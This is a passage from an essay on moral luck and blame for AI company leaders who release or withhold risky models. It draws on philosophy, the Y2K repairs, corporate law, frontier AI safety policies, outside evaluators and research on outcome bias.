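In another of Sartorio's examples, a dangerous chemical has leaked at a plant, and the only way to prevent an explosion is for two employees in different rooms to press their buttons at the same moment. They have no time to get in touch. Each knows what he is supposed to do but decides to keep reading his magazine. Each can correctly say that pressing his own button would have achieved nothing, because the other man didn't press his. Sartorio answers that each is responsible for their joint failure to press the buttons, and that this joint failure caused the explosion.

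Two AI leaders could easily be in this position, if a pause would reduce the danger only if both companies paused. Each can say that pausing alone would have made no difference, and if we accept both excuses, nobody is to blame for a disaster that the two of them could have prevented. Unlike the employees at the plant, though, the leaders have time to discuss a joint pause. The excuse would be much better coming from a leader who had offered to pause and been refused, since she would have done her part.

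A leader who says that rivals would have released anyway may also have helped to make that true. If her last release pushed them to hurry, her claim may be correct only because of what she did before. Ordinary judgements seem to take such influence into account. In *Responsibility for influencing others*, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026) found across three experiments that people assign more responsibility to those who can influence others, and more still to those who knew about their potential impact.

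People give the excuse some weight, at least when assigning credit. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) told participants about a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor who build a ship together. Participants held a craftsperson less responsible for the ship when other villagers could more easily have taken their place. The experiments dealt with successes, and people may not assign blame for deaths in the same way. The researchers also ran versions with physical objects instead of people, and said in a later corrigendum that they had not randomly assigned participants to the two versions. This weakens comparisons between people and objects more than it weakens the finding about replacement. In *Attributing Responsibility*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013) noted that people sometimes hold individuals responsible even when their contribution made no relevant difference to the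 outcome.

Wu and Gerstenberg also describe an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, in which more participants were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. In a market, a trader can think that somebody else will make the deal if she doesn't. That excuse seems to make people willing to do things they would otherwise refuse, which is a reason to be wary of it even when it is true.

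### Blame without a theory of causation

Matthew Talbert thinks we can blame the assassins without solving any of these puzzles. On his account, blaming people involves resenting them, and resentment is fitting when they have shown disregard for others. A bad outcome is not in itself disregard, and neither is causing one. Talbert thinks that if we knew what the assassins wanted, what they understood and why they fired, it would be strange to need a theory of causation to decide whether to resent them.

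Talbert discusses a case that resembles the leader and her rival. A man is about to cross a desert with a canteen of water. Billy, who wants him dead, replaces the water with a poison that kills by dehydration. Suzy, who also wants him dead, later steals the canteen, and the man dies of thirst. Suzy took away only something that would have killed him, and he never drank Billy's poison. The theft hastened his death if the poison was slow and delayed it if the poison was fast. Talbert finds it implausible that Suzy's blameworthiness depends on how fast the poison worked. If Talbert is right, we don't need to know how soon a rival would have released a dangerous model to decide how much to blame the leader who released hers first.

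The rival's plans can lower the leader's blame only if they were part of her reason for releasing the model. She may have released a fairly safe model to keep a much worse one off the market, which would show some regard for the people at risk. If she first heard of the plans at the inquiry, they were no part of her reason.

Bernstein argues in *Causal and Moral Indeterminacy* that if it is indeterminate what caused what, moral responsibility can be indeterminate too. In her example, Jane has one bullet left and could save any one of four soldiers from the enemy. She can't bring herself to choose, and all four die. There is no fact about *which* death Jane caused. Bernstein says that if we judge Jane without regard to the deaths, we leave out what matters most to the soldiers' families. Talbert replies that the important question is why Jane did nothing. We will blame her very little if a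 mental disorder made it almost impossible for her to decide, and a great deal if she didn't care about the soldiers. Knowing which soldier she would have saved doesn't help in either case.

Lang argues that outcomes can affect how bad a person's intentions are. He imagines Dylan and Akira, who each press one of two buttons at random, knowing that either will injure somebody innocent. Dylan's button kills ten people and Akira's breaks one person's arm. Lang thinks this makes Dylan's intention morally worse, and so makes Dylan more blameworthy. Talbert accepts that it is more regrettable that Dylan had his intention, but denies that Dylan showed greater disregard for others than Akira did. Talbert seems to be right, because Akira was just as ready to press the button that killed ten people.

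On his view, the mother's question still has a point. He thinks that if two people act with equal malice and only one causes harm, it is reasonable for that person to bear the cost of compensating the victim. What would have happened otherwise could therefore help settle what a company must pay, even if it doesn't change how much the leader is to blame. Given the odds in the example, the leader can at least tell the mother that holding the model back would probably have prevented the disaster.

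### Disasters that never happened

A leader who prevents a catastrophe should do very well by the counterfactual standard, but she will struggle to show that she prevented it. Suppose the leader in the example holds her model back and nothing happens. This is the result in 98 of 100 cases, and releasing would have led to disaster in 4 of those 98 in version one and 5 in version two. The chance that her caution prevented a disaster is therefore about 4% or 5%. Holding was still the less dangerous policy, but nearly every leader who held and saw no disaster could have released safely, and nobody could tell which leaders had prevented one.

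Something similar happened with the repairs made to computers worldwide before 1 January 2000. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that they would fail or make mistakes when they reached "00". The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) put American spending on the problem at about $100 billion. In the event, some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice and a spy satellite system worked less well for a time, but nothing serious broke down. Scientific American's *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's* describes how some people praised the huge effort to prevent a disaster, while others thought it had all been hype and corporate greed.

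The critics' counterfactual argument was that countries that did much less seemed to come through nearly as well. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* mentions South Korea and Russia as the examples people cited. Barton, a New Zealand journalist, reported that the research company IDC put the cost of overstating the problem at $70 billion worldwide. The economist John Quiggin (2005) wrote in *The Y2K scare* that most of the spending was, in retrospect, unproductive or at least misdirected.

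Those who had organised the repairs replied that the comparison was unfair. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, told Barton that countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam depended much less on technology. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), created under United Nations auspices, added that late starters had benefited from others' earlier work. The estimated cost of repairs fell from one or two dollars per line of code in 1996 to a few pennies as the tools improved. The early starters had also found out which machines were really at risk. So what happened in the countries that did little does not show what would have happened if *nobody* had done much. Some failures also went unreported. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes the committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, as saying that many people abroad were embarrassed and didn't talk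 about their problems.

The Senate committee and the Cooperation Center had both led the effort and, unsurprisingly, called it a success. Their argument about late starters is still good, though it also implies that some early spenders would have done better to wait if others had gone first. Quiggin's claim could be true even if the repairs to bank and payroll systems prevented a great deal of harm, because he is criticising how much people spent and on what. The alternatives included many smaller and better-aimed programmes, and no country's experience shows exactly what any of those would have achieved. The Center conceded that the full extent of the threat "will never be known".

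Some of these decisions are easier to judge by the evidence people had. According to the Senate Special Committee, projections in late 1998 and early 1999 suggested that 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and power plants, would fail. Testing in the last three months of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. A manager who paid to check her chips early in 1999 was acting on a reasonable estimate, even if none of them was faulty. A manager who paid for the same checks that December, when the new figure was available, had much less justification, although the same uneventful new year followed both decisions.

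Neither side got much credit for being right. Quiggin, who had predicted few critical problems anywhere, later wrote in *Y2K* that people like him received "vindication, but no credit". He also complained that there had been almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the problem was or on the costs and benefits of different responses. Such research would have given people judging the response in 2000 better evidence than the absence of major failures.

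An AI leader who holds back a model, as some companies did in 2026, will often have less evidence of what would have happened otherwise than people had for the year 2000 computer bug. Well over a hundred countries dealt with that bug in their own ways, and a programmer could take an unrepaired copy of a program, set the clock forward and watch it fail. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be to keep testing the model it held back. If the testers found a serious weakness, that would show that the danger was real, but not that a hostile user would have found and used the weakness.

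The harm done by excessive caution can also be invisible. A withheld model might have helped doctors save patients who instead died, and their families will never know that they have grounds for complaint. In the year-2000 case, everyone could see what caution cost but not what it had prevented. With a withheld AI model that might have saved lives, it is hard to see either the harm caution caused or the harm it prevented.

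### Facts that nobody could have known

Sartorio borrows an example in which a man sees a child drowning, thinks he could easily save the child and decides not to bother. The child dies. The man doesn't know that the water is full of sharks, which would have attacked him before he reached the child. By the counterfactual standard he is not to blame for the death, because the child would have died anyway. Sartorio is exploring what people who believe in resultant moral luck would have to accept, and she says the sharks seem to relieve him of at least some responsibility. Talbert agrees that he is not responsible for the death, but sees no reason to resent him any less, because we learn nothing better about him when we find out about the sharks.

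Suppose an AI leader takes a reckless risk and attackers use her company's model to kill people. Years later, investigators discover that the attackers had a rival's model ready and would have killed the same people with it. If that lowers her blame, she has been very lucky. Another leader who took the same risk for the same reasons, but whose attackers had no second model, would deserve more blame, and the difference in blame would depend on an attack that never took place.

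The counterfactual standard is worse for a careful leader. In version two of the example, releasing would have prevented every disaster that follows a decision to hold. A judge who applied the standard would condemn the leader in all of those cases, although holding was the less dangerous choice and no evidence available to her suggested otherwise. Someone who believes in resultant moral luck could soften this by adopting Otsuka's principle, on which bad luck can add to blame only if the person could have been entirely blameless, and saying that a leader who chose well is blameless. The unknown facts would then count only against leaders who were already at fault. But the judge would have to decide who was at fault before asking what would have happened otherwise, and the counterfactual standard cannot be used to decide that.

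It seems wrong to blame a leader for missing a fact that nobody could have known, but not for missing one that was in a staff report she never read.

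## Judging leaders by the quality of their reasoning

A leader who never read the staff report can truthfully say she didn't know about the danger it described, but few people would accept that as an excuse. The reasoning standard applies the same idea to her whole decision.

Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, argues that finding things out is part of moral responsibility, not just a preliminary to it. This is often easy to miss in philosophers' test cases, where we know for certain that the runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls the lever. Parents deciding whether to limit their children's television don't have that certainty, and much of their difficulty is working out what television does to children. If they mean well but never think about its effects, they have fallen short morally as well as intellectually.

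Rosebury also describes a motorist who drives through a city at eighty miles an hour after dark. He doesn't intend to hit anyone, but he knows that such speeds make it more likely, and he is to blame for ignoring what he knows. Often a person doesn't know enough, and he may then have to find out more or, if he can't, think carefully about what his ignorance means for his plans. Rosebury holds that we can reasonably expect more inquiry the more serious the matter is, and that some offices carry special obligations to use knowledge. Both points apply strongly to the head of a company whose models might kill thousands of people.

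She also has to consider what might distort her own judgement. Rosebury's examples include a vested interest and a poor record of judging character. He adds that at some point it is better to act than to ask more questions, and that too much questioning can itself be blameworthy. So a leader does not have to test a model indefinitely, and she might be at fault if she withheld a valuable medical tool for years to run more studies.

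### The leader who skipped the tests

Suppose a leader skips the safety tests in order to launch before a rival, and the model happens to be safe. Rosebury's analysis of Nagel's parent, who leaves the baby in the bath with the tap running, applies well to her. If the baby drowns, he writes, this is "negligence multiplied by disaster", and if it survives, "negligence multiplied by nothing much". Nagel also multiplied fault by harm, but he did so to measure blame. Rosebury uses the product only to describe how bad the whole episode was, and he holds the parent equally to blame either way. The memory can still bring the lucky parent out in a cold sweat because what he did might have led to something awful.

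William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, describes a case in which people did check. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most things a human can.) Before the first atomic bomb test, some scientists worried that the explosion would ignite the upper atmosphere and end all life on Earth. Saunders says their calculations ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt, and he would have opposed the test if the evidence had been much weaker. The atmosphere would not have ignited even if nobody had done the calculations, but we would think very badly of scientists who had set off the bomb without doing them.

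Now suppose the untested model is dangerous, people die, and the leader pleads that she had no idea. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance, because she could and should have known. Holly Smith's 1983 article "Culpable Ignorance" discusses a doctor who has not kept up with his medical journals and, in good faith, gives a premature baby too much oxygen, damaging its eyesight. Philosophers disagree about whether he is to blame for the treatment or only for not reading. This distinction helps the leader less, because she knew when she signed the release that nobody had tested the model.

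The expected-effect standard doesn't clearly settle whether the lucky leader chose wrongly. In the earlier example, releasing an untested model was riskier than holding it, but releasing one that had tested well was safer than holding it. So if her model would have tested well, releasing it was wrong given the evidence she had but right given the evidence she could have had. By the reasoning standard, she was at fault for deciding without testing the model, whatever the test would have shown.

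### Good reasoning and good choices

Good reasoning can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose a leader commissions thorough tests, invites criticism and takes her time, but her statisticians make a subtle mistake that two outside reviewers also miss. The statisticians tell her the risk of releasing the model is 1%, when their data imply 5%, and she releases it. By the expected-effect standard she chose wrongly, since a correct analysis would have favoured holding the model back, but it is hard to see what we could blame her for.

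Another leader has an excellent test report on her desk, never opens it, and releases the model because the launch will raise the value of her shares. The evidence supports the release, but she doesn't know that.

Which standard to use depends partly on the decision. A regulator who discovers the statistical mistake before the launch should stop the release, however conscientious the leader has been. A board choosing someone to make the next ten decisions should prefer the first leader, for the reason Enoch gave about the coach. On blame, Rosebury's argument favours the reasoning standard. Rosebury answers Williams's gibe about professors of art by saying that Gauguin did not need to be certain of his talent, but could fairly be blamed for not trying to find out whether he had it. He should also have asked whether he needed to leave his family to become a great painter, and whether the thought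 of them would spoil his work. If he did all this as well as he could and still failed, Rosebury calls it a practical failure but not a moral one.

### How courts judge directors

Courts already judge some leaders in roughly this way. When shareholders sue a company's directors over a decision, American judges apply the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholders overturn that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors stood to gain personally, the court will rarely consider whether the decision was wise or how it turned out.

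Directors can also lose in court when the result looks good. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Delaware found that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had been grossly negligent in approving its sale. The price was well above the shares' market price, but the directors had agreed to it after a meeting of about two hours, relying on a short oral presentation without a proper study of the company's value. The following year Delaware changed its law to let companies shield directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness.

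Judges have good reasons for restraint, since they know less about business than directors do and would be judging with hindsight. Shareholders have also chosen to take on the company's risks, and can spread their money among many companies. The people endangered by an AI release have usually made no such choice. An inquiry into a release could therefore examine how the leader decided, as a court does, but demand much more of her than the absence of gross negligence.

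### Questions an inquiry could ask

Anyone can claim to have reasoned well. An inquiry would do better to ask questions whose answers it can check against documents and witnesses:

- What evidence did the leader seek, and what did she choose not to find out?
- Who was free to object, and what happened to the people who did?
- Who stood to profit, and did anyone without such an interest take part?
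- What limits did the leader set beforehand, and did she keep to them?

Saunders spent three years at OpenAI working on how to control very capable AI, and his principles for companies racing to build AGI are relevant to all four. He ranks the evidence for a system's safety from mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI, down to "vibes". An argument that no independent person has examined comes second from the bottom. Where catastrophe is possible, he also finds it unacceptable to patch one dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause, since nobody can tell how many similar problems remain. He wants the benefits to exceed the risks by a wide margin, perhaps ten to one, in case the calculations are wrong. Requiring that ratio might stop careful companies from doing almost anything, but a leader who goes ahead because the benefits are 1.1 times the risks is trusting her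 figures far more than she should.

Saunders would not leave a high-risk decision only to people with vast amounts of money or power at stake. He doubts that even people who have spent years building a system and making it safe can think critically about how it might go wrong. He also says that a company racing to build AI should write down the conditions under which it would stop, such as having a big enough lead, and should keep checking how close its rivals are.

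Saunders's account of OpenAI shows why the freedom to object matters. He says the first draft of the company's rules for dangerous capabilities did not mention whether it would release models at the most severe level of risk. After he and several colleagues spoke up, OpenAI added a commitment not to release such models unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive could still override the Safety Advisory Group, the staff who advise on these decisions. OpenAI's exit agreements also threatened departing employees with the loss of equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company, so it could have fired a dissenting adviser and then pressed him into silence. Saunders says OpenAI has taken steps to undo those agreements, though only after they became public. He resigned over such matters and gives one side of the story, but OpenAI's published *Preparedness Framework*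 supports his claim about the advisory group. It allows the company's leadership to approve or reject the group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

### What companies now write down

In the February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, requires each report to cover the threats the company considered, its test results and its safeguards, and to explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Usually the chief executive and one other officer make the decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals' models pose anyway, the company must also describe what it knows about those rivals, and the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an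 outside body that chooses some of the directors.

The policy also lets staff flag breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. At least 200 employees see each report in full, whereas before July the policy promised this to all staff with regular clearance. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its main procedures. Like a court applying the business judgment rule, the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", though a company that chooses its own reviewer has more influence than one facing an audit required by statute.

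One part of the reports mixes two standards. When Anthropic reviews certain earlier decisions to use a model internally, it discusses how it made them and whether they still look reasonable given new information. A decision that was reasonable at the time can look unreasonable now, so readers need a separate assessment for each point in time.

Anthropic's record on limits is more awkward. As GovAI notes, earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The rewritten policy makes narrower commitments, such as delaying a highly capable model while Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Changing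 a limit can be justified when new evidence shows that it was in the wrong place. But Anthropic's main reason was that rivals might press on while it paused, which it could have foreseen when it first made the promise in 2023.

OpenAI has moved towards safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear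 power would be hard.

The guidelines don't cover the release of a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They would still help an inquiry, because OpenAI recommends storing unalterable transcripts of what its AI agents do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from one stage to the next. It adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group, which is not a promise that they will be.

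### Does asking for reasons improve them?

Leaders who know they will have to explain themselves might reason better, or they might only get better at explaining. In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on people who expect to justify their judgements. They concluded that only some kinds of accountability encourage careful, self-critical thought. It helps if people know before they form an opinion that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they can't guess. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how they reached their judgement. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

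By that measure, Anthropic's outside reviews come rather late. Reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it, and by then the chief executive has normally approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move these reviews earlier.

Later work complicates the case for looking only at process. In 2017 Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported on a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. They randomly made each participant accountable for their results, their reasoning process, both or neither. Forecasters accountable for results became more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for process were better at sharing what they knew, and those accountable for both had some of each advantage.

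Forecasters in a tournament repeatedly find out whether they were right, but a leader judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe may learn nothing useful until it is too late. The tournament evidence therefore supports holding her accountable for results mainly on her smaller predictions along the way, such as how long the safeguards will withstand professional attackers. A company could score those predictions to help its board decide how far to trust her larger estimates.

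### When the record misleads

If a leader chooses a launch date in March and asks her staff for a safety case in May, they will understand that she wants it to support the launch. Dated records and drafts offer some protection against this. Investigators can check whether the test results existed before the company fixed the launch, whether anyone had written down what result would stop it, and whether the process has ever stopped anything. OpenAI cites holding back its model GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of its caution. A refusal of that kind is better evidence of a working process than a long run of approvals, because a process that approved everything would also produce those approvals.

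A leader can also reason soundly from a self-serving premise. Suppose the leader in the release example persuades herself that a reckless rival raises the risk of holding from 2% to 8%. Releasing at 5% then looks safer, and every later step in her safety case may be faultless. Saunders says that companies in a race reason this way when they justify doing something they admit would otherwise be bad by claiming it is better for the world that they win.

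Rosebury can partly meet this objection, because the duty to inquire covers premises too, especially the ones it suits us to believe. He thinks that even sincere defenders of Hitler or Stalin may be to blame if they did not look into the facts as energetically as such grave matters required. But a leader may have examined her premise at length with advisers who all worked in the same industry and all believed it. Reviewers who checked only her procedure would probably find no fault. To catch the mistake, they would have to examine the evidence about the rivals, which means going back to expected effects.

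Outsiders, however, seldom see the reasoning. Rosebury admits that while bystanders may be able to assure a lorry driver that he was not negligent, nobody can testify that Gauguin did his best in making up his mind, so people may blame him undeservedly. Rosebury calls this bad luck in reputation, which fuller information could in principle correct. A company's decision leaves more evidence than a painter's, but the company holds that evidence and has some good reasons not to publish all of it. Anthropic points out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

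In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first arrangement, announced on 15 October. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish. The companies also choose who evaluates them, so an evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to soften its criticism.

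OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

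This last restriction matters more for judging a leader than for judging a model. Apollo can learn much about a model from training data and its own experiments, but it will often have to ask an engineer whether they objected to a decision and whether anyone listened. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff. Without such access, outsiders are likely to judge how careful a leader was by how the decision turned out.

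## What one outcome shows, and what people infer from it

In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He blockaded the island instead of bombing it. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, and no war followed. Kennedy's admirers gave him the credit, but in 1969 Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised him during the crisis, attributed the escape to "plain dumb luck", according to a History News Network review of Martin Sherwin's book *Gambling with Armageddon*.

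Acheson was not a neutral judge. According to Time's *The Diplomat Who Did Not Want to Be Liked*, he had urged Kennedy to bomb the Soviet installations, so his own advice looks bad if Kennedy's skill kept the peace. The people he was contradicting weren't neutral either. Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* notes that the early histories came mostly from insiders who favoured Kennedy, such as his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. Acheson was replying to the best-known of these, a memoir that Kennedy's brother Robert drafted to help his own presidential campaign.

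Motives aside, the disagreement is about how much an outcome shows about the decision behind it. Acheson thought that a good ending proved very little about how well Kennedy had chosen, and many people would say the same about an AI release that does no harm. But results must be some evidence, because if every nuclear crisis since 1945 had ended in war, we would think much worse of how governments handle them.

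### What a safe release is worth

Suppose the leader of an AI company estimates a 1% risk that her new model will cause a disaster, and a critic estimates 20%. We have no reason to favor either estimate, so we treat them as equally likely to be right and ignore, for now, the possibility that both are wrong. The leader releases the model, and it causes no disaster.

Suppose there are 200 releases like this one, with the leader right about the risk in 100 of them and the critic right in the other 100. In the first group 99 releases end safely, and in the second group 80 do. Of the 179 safe releases, the leader was right about 99, or 55%. So a safe release should raise our confidence in her estimate only from 50% to 55%. The change is small because the critic also expected the release to go well, though with less certainty.

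We would learn far more from a disaster. One release in the first group ends badly, compared with 20 in the second, so the critic was right about 20 of the 21 disasters, or 95%.

The evidence from safe releases adds up slowly. Each safe release multiplies the odds in the leader's favour by 99/80, or about 1.24. After 14 of them the odds are nearly 20 to 1 that she is right, but a disaster on the fifteenth would return the odds almost exactly to where they started.

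People who trusted the leader from the beginning will read the same results differently from people who distrusted her. The table shows how much confidence each group should have in her estimate afterwards.

| Confidence in the leader at the start | After one safe release | After 14 safe releases | After one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 69% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 55% | 95% | 5% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% | 31% |

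Someone who began with 90% confidence in her can reasonably think, even after a disaster, that her estimate has nearly a one in three chance of being right. They aren't necessarily making excuses for her. But anyone who says a single safe release vindicated her is going well beyond the evidence, whatever they thought of her before.

Smaller disagreements take much longer to settle. If the critic had said 3% rather than 20%, it would take about 147 safe releases to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the leader's favour, and a disaster would leave the critic only 75% likely to be right. No company will release 147 comparable models, so results will never settle the dispute, even though the difference between 1% and 3% may matter a great deal when thousands of lives are at stake.

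Fourteen releases count as fourteen pieces of evidence only if they are independent. If all the models share one weakness that no hostile user has yet looked for, fourteen releases without incident are hardly better evidence than one, and our estimate should be closer to 55% than to 95%. The critic may agree that the company's earlier models were nearly harmless but think the new one is dangerous because it can do things they couldn't. The leader then can't cite the earlier releases against him, since the critic also expected them to go well.

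A leader's estimate of a risk can be wrong without being blameworthy. After a disaster we should think that the risk was probably close to 20%, but that doesn't mean she could have known this when she signed the release. If the best evidence at the time supported 1%, she was mistaken but not at fault, like the leader whose statisticians misled her. A high risk doesn't prove that a choice was wrong, either. Acheson may have been right that the blockade could easily have ended in war, but Kennedy's alternatives included bombing, which might have been even more dangerous.

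### If nobody survives to judge

If a disaster would kill everyone, anyone left to look back on a release will see a success. If the critic is right, people would survive one release in only 80 histories out of 100. After fourteen releases, there would be survivors in about 4 histories out of 100 if the critic is right and about 87 if the leader is, and all of them would see a perfect record.

Survivors' own survival seems to be evidence that the leader was right, though philosophers disagree about this. In the two groups of 100 histories, about 91 have survivors, and the leader was right in 87 of those, so survivors who believe her will be correct about 95% of the time. Some philosophers say that survivors learn nothing from their survival because they couldn't have observed anything else. But a prisoner who is still alive after twenty expert marksmen fire at him has good reason to suspect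 that they meant to miss, even though he could never have found himself dead.

Even so, it would be reckless to settle the dispute by continuing the releases. If the critic is right, the chance of surviving fourteen of them is about 4%, and a catastrophe would kill everyone who could have learned from it. Any evidence against the leader therefore has to come from something other than the final results.

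### Near misses

Historians changed their view of the Cuban crisis as they learned more about what happened during it, even though its ending stayed the same. Marine Corps University describes their shift from the insiders' story to one of "a dangerous draw", which the two sides reached only after misconceptions, miscalculation, a last-minute compromise and good luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied false alarms and accidents in this crisis and other episodes, thinks safety systems deserve only part of the credit for preventing war. He gives more of it to individuals' common sense, luck, and things outside the military's control, such as the prudence of Soviet fighter pilots.

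Near misses like these can be much better evidence than a peaceful ending. Suppose the leader and the critic also disagree about how often a release will come close to disaster without causing one. (These numbers too are invented.)

| What happens after a release | If the leader is right | If the critic is right |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 1% | 20% |
| Near miss | 4% | 40% |
| Neither | 95% | 40% |

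The risks of disaster are the same as before, but a near miss is ten times as likely if the critic is right. If we started out undecided, one near miss should leave us 91% confident that the critic is right. Counting that release as a success would instead have left us 55% confident in the leader.

A leader who believes her own estimate should also want investigators to look carefully for near misses. If they find none, she is 70% likely to be right after one release, rather than 55%. She would need only four such releases, instead of fourteen, to reach odds of better than 20 to 1 that she is right.

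It isn't always obvious what counts as a near miss. Suppose an attacker gets past a company's first safeguard and the second one stops him. The company will say that its system worked, and critics will say that it nearly failed. Which view fits better depends on what prevented the harm. If the company built the second safeguard to catch people who got past the first, and it would catch nearly all of them, the episode fits the leader's estimate fairly well. If the attack failed because the attacker mistyped a command, it fits the critic's. The luckier of the two leaders had no near miss in the ordinary sense, because nobody came close to finding the weakness in her model.

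A count of near misses is also easy to misread, because a company that searches hard for them will find more than one that doesn't. Judges comparing two companies' totals would need to know how much monitoring each did, or they would penalize the company that searched harder. Companies usually hold that information themselves, along with the records of how their leaders reasoned.

Ignoring near misses can do damage later. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons creates danger, and examines several failures to learn from past crises, with France as a particularly acute case. He wants security scholars to take luck seriously. The same overconfidence could easily arise in an AI company. Managers who take a run of releases without incident as proof that their tests work may well cut the tests short, making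 the next release riskier than any before it.

### What a disaster suggests about the leader

The results discussed so far are evidence of how dangerous the model is. They can also be evidence of how careful the leader was, as the epistemic argument holds, and we can roughly estimate how strong that evidence is.

In the earlier example, models that had tested well caused a disaster in 1% of releases, and untested models in 5%. If one leader in ten skips the tests, then out of 10,000 releases, the 1,000 untested ones lead to 50 disasters and the 9,000 tested ones lead to 90. So if all we know is that a release ended in disaster, the chance that the leader skipped the tests rises from 10% to 50 in 140, or about 36%.

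That is a big rise, and it justifies an investigation. But nearly two-thirds of the leaders in this position would have tested their models properly, so a newspaper that assumed negligence after every disaster would usually be wrong. If half of all leaders skipped the tests, the same reasoning would put the chance that this leader had skipped them at 83%. How much we should suspect a leader therefore depends heavily on how careful leaders in the industry usually are.

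A safe release tells us almost nothing about her conduct. It lowers the chance that she skipped the tests from 10% to about 9.6%.

Judging by outcomes can therefore be reasonable. After a disaster, a sensible judge who lacks other information will change her mind a good deal about the risk and rather less about the leader's care. A success will hardly change her mind about either. Psychologists can test whether real people reason this way.

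### The heart operation

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published the five classic experiments in 1988. In the first, they asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to evaluate the medical decisions in 15 descriptions, some of which differed only in whether the decision turned out well. The students rated the same decision higher when it had succeeded.

The experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it online with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), after publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only replication and records it as successful.

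Participants read about a 55-year-old man who had to give up work he enjoyed because of chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. Either the man or his physician decided to go ahead. Each participant then learned whether the operation had succeeded or failed, and rated the decision on a seven-point scale. The lowest rating meant that the decision was incorrect and inexcusable, and the highest meant that it was clearly correct and the opposite decision would have been inexcusable.

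On the numbers given, the decision looks like a good one even if the operation fails. Without the operation, the man can expect 10 more years, in pain. With it, he has a 92% chance of about 15 more years, mostly without pain, so he can expect nearly 14 on average.

People who read that it had failed still rated the decision much lower, by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread). If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about the success would rate the decision higher than a randomly chosen person who read about the failure 71% to 78% of the time. If the outcome had made no difference, the figure would have been 50%.

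This is hard to explain as a reasonable suspicion of carelessness. Participants knew the risk, and they had to answer a question about what percentage of patients die from the operation before they could continue. Some may have taken a failure as a sign that this patient was frailer than average and that his physician should have noticed, but there was nothing about this in the story.

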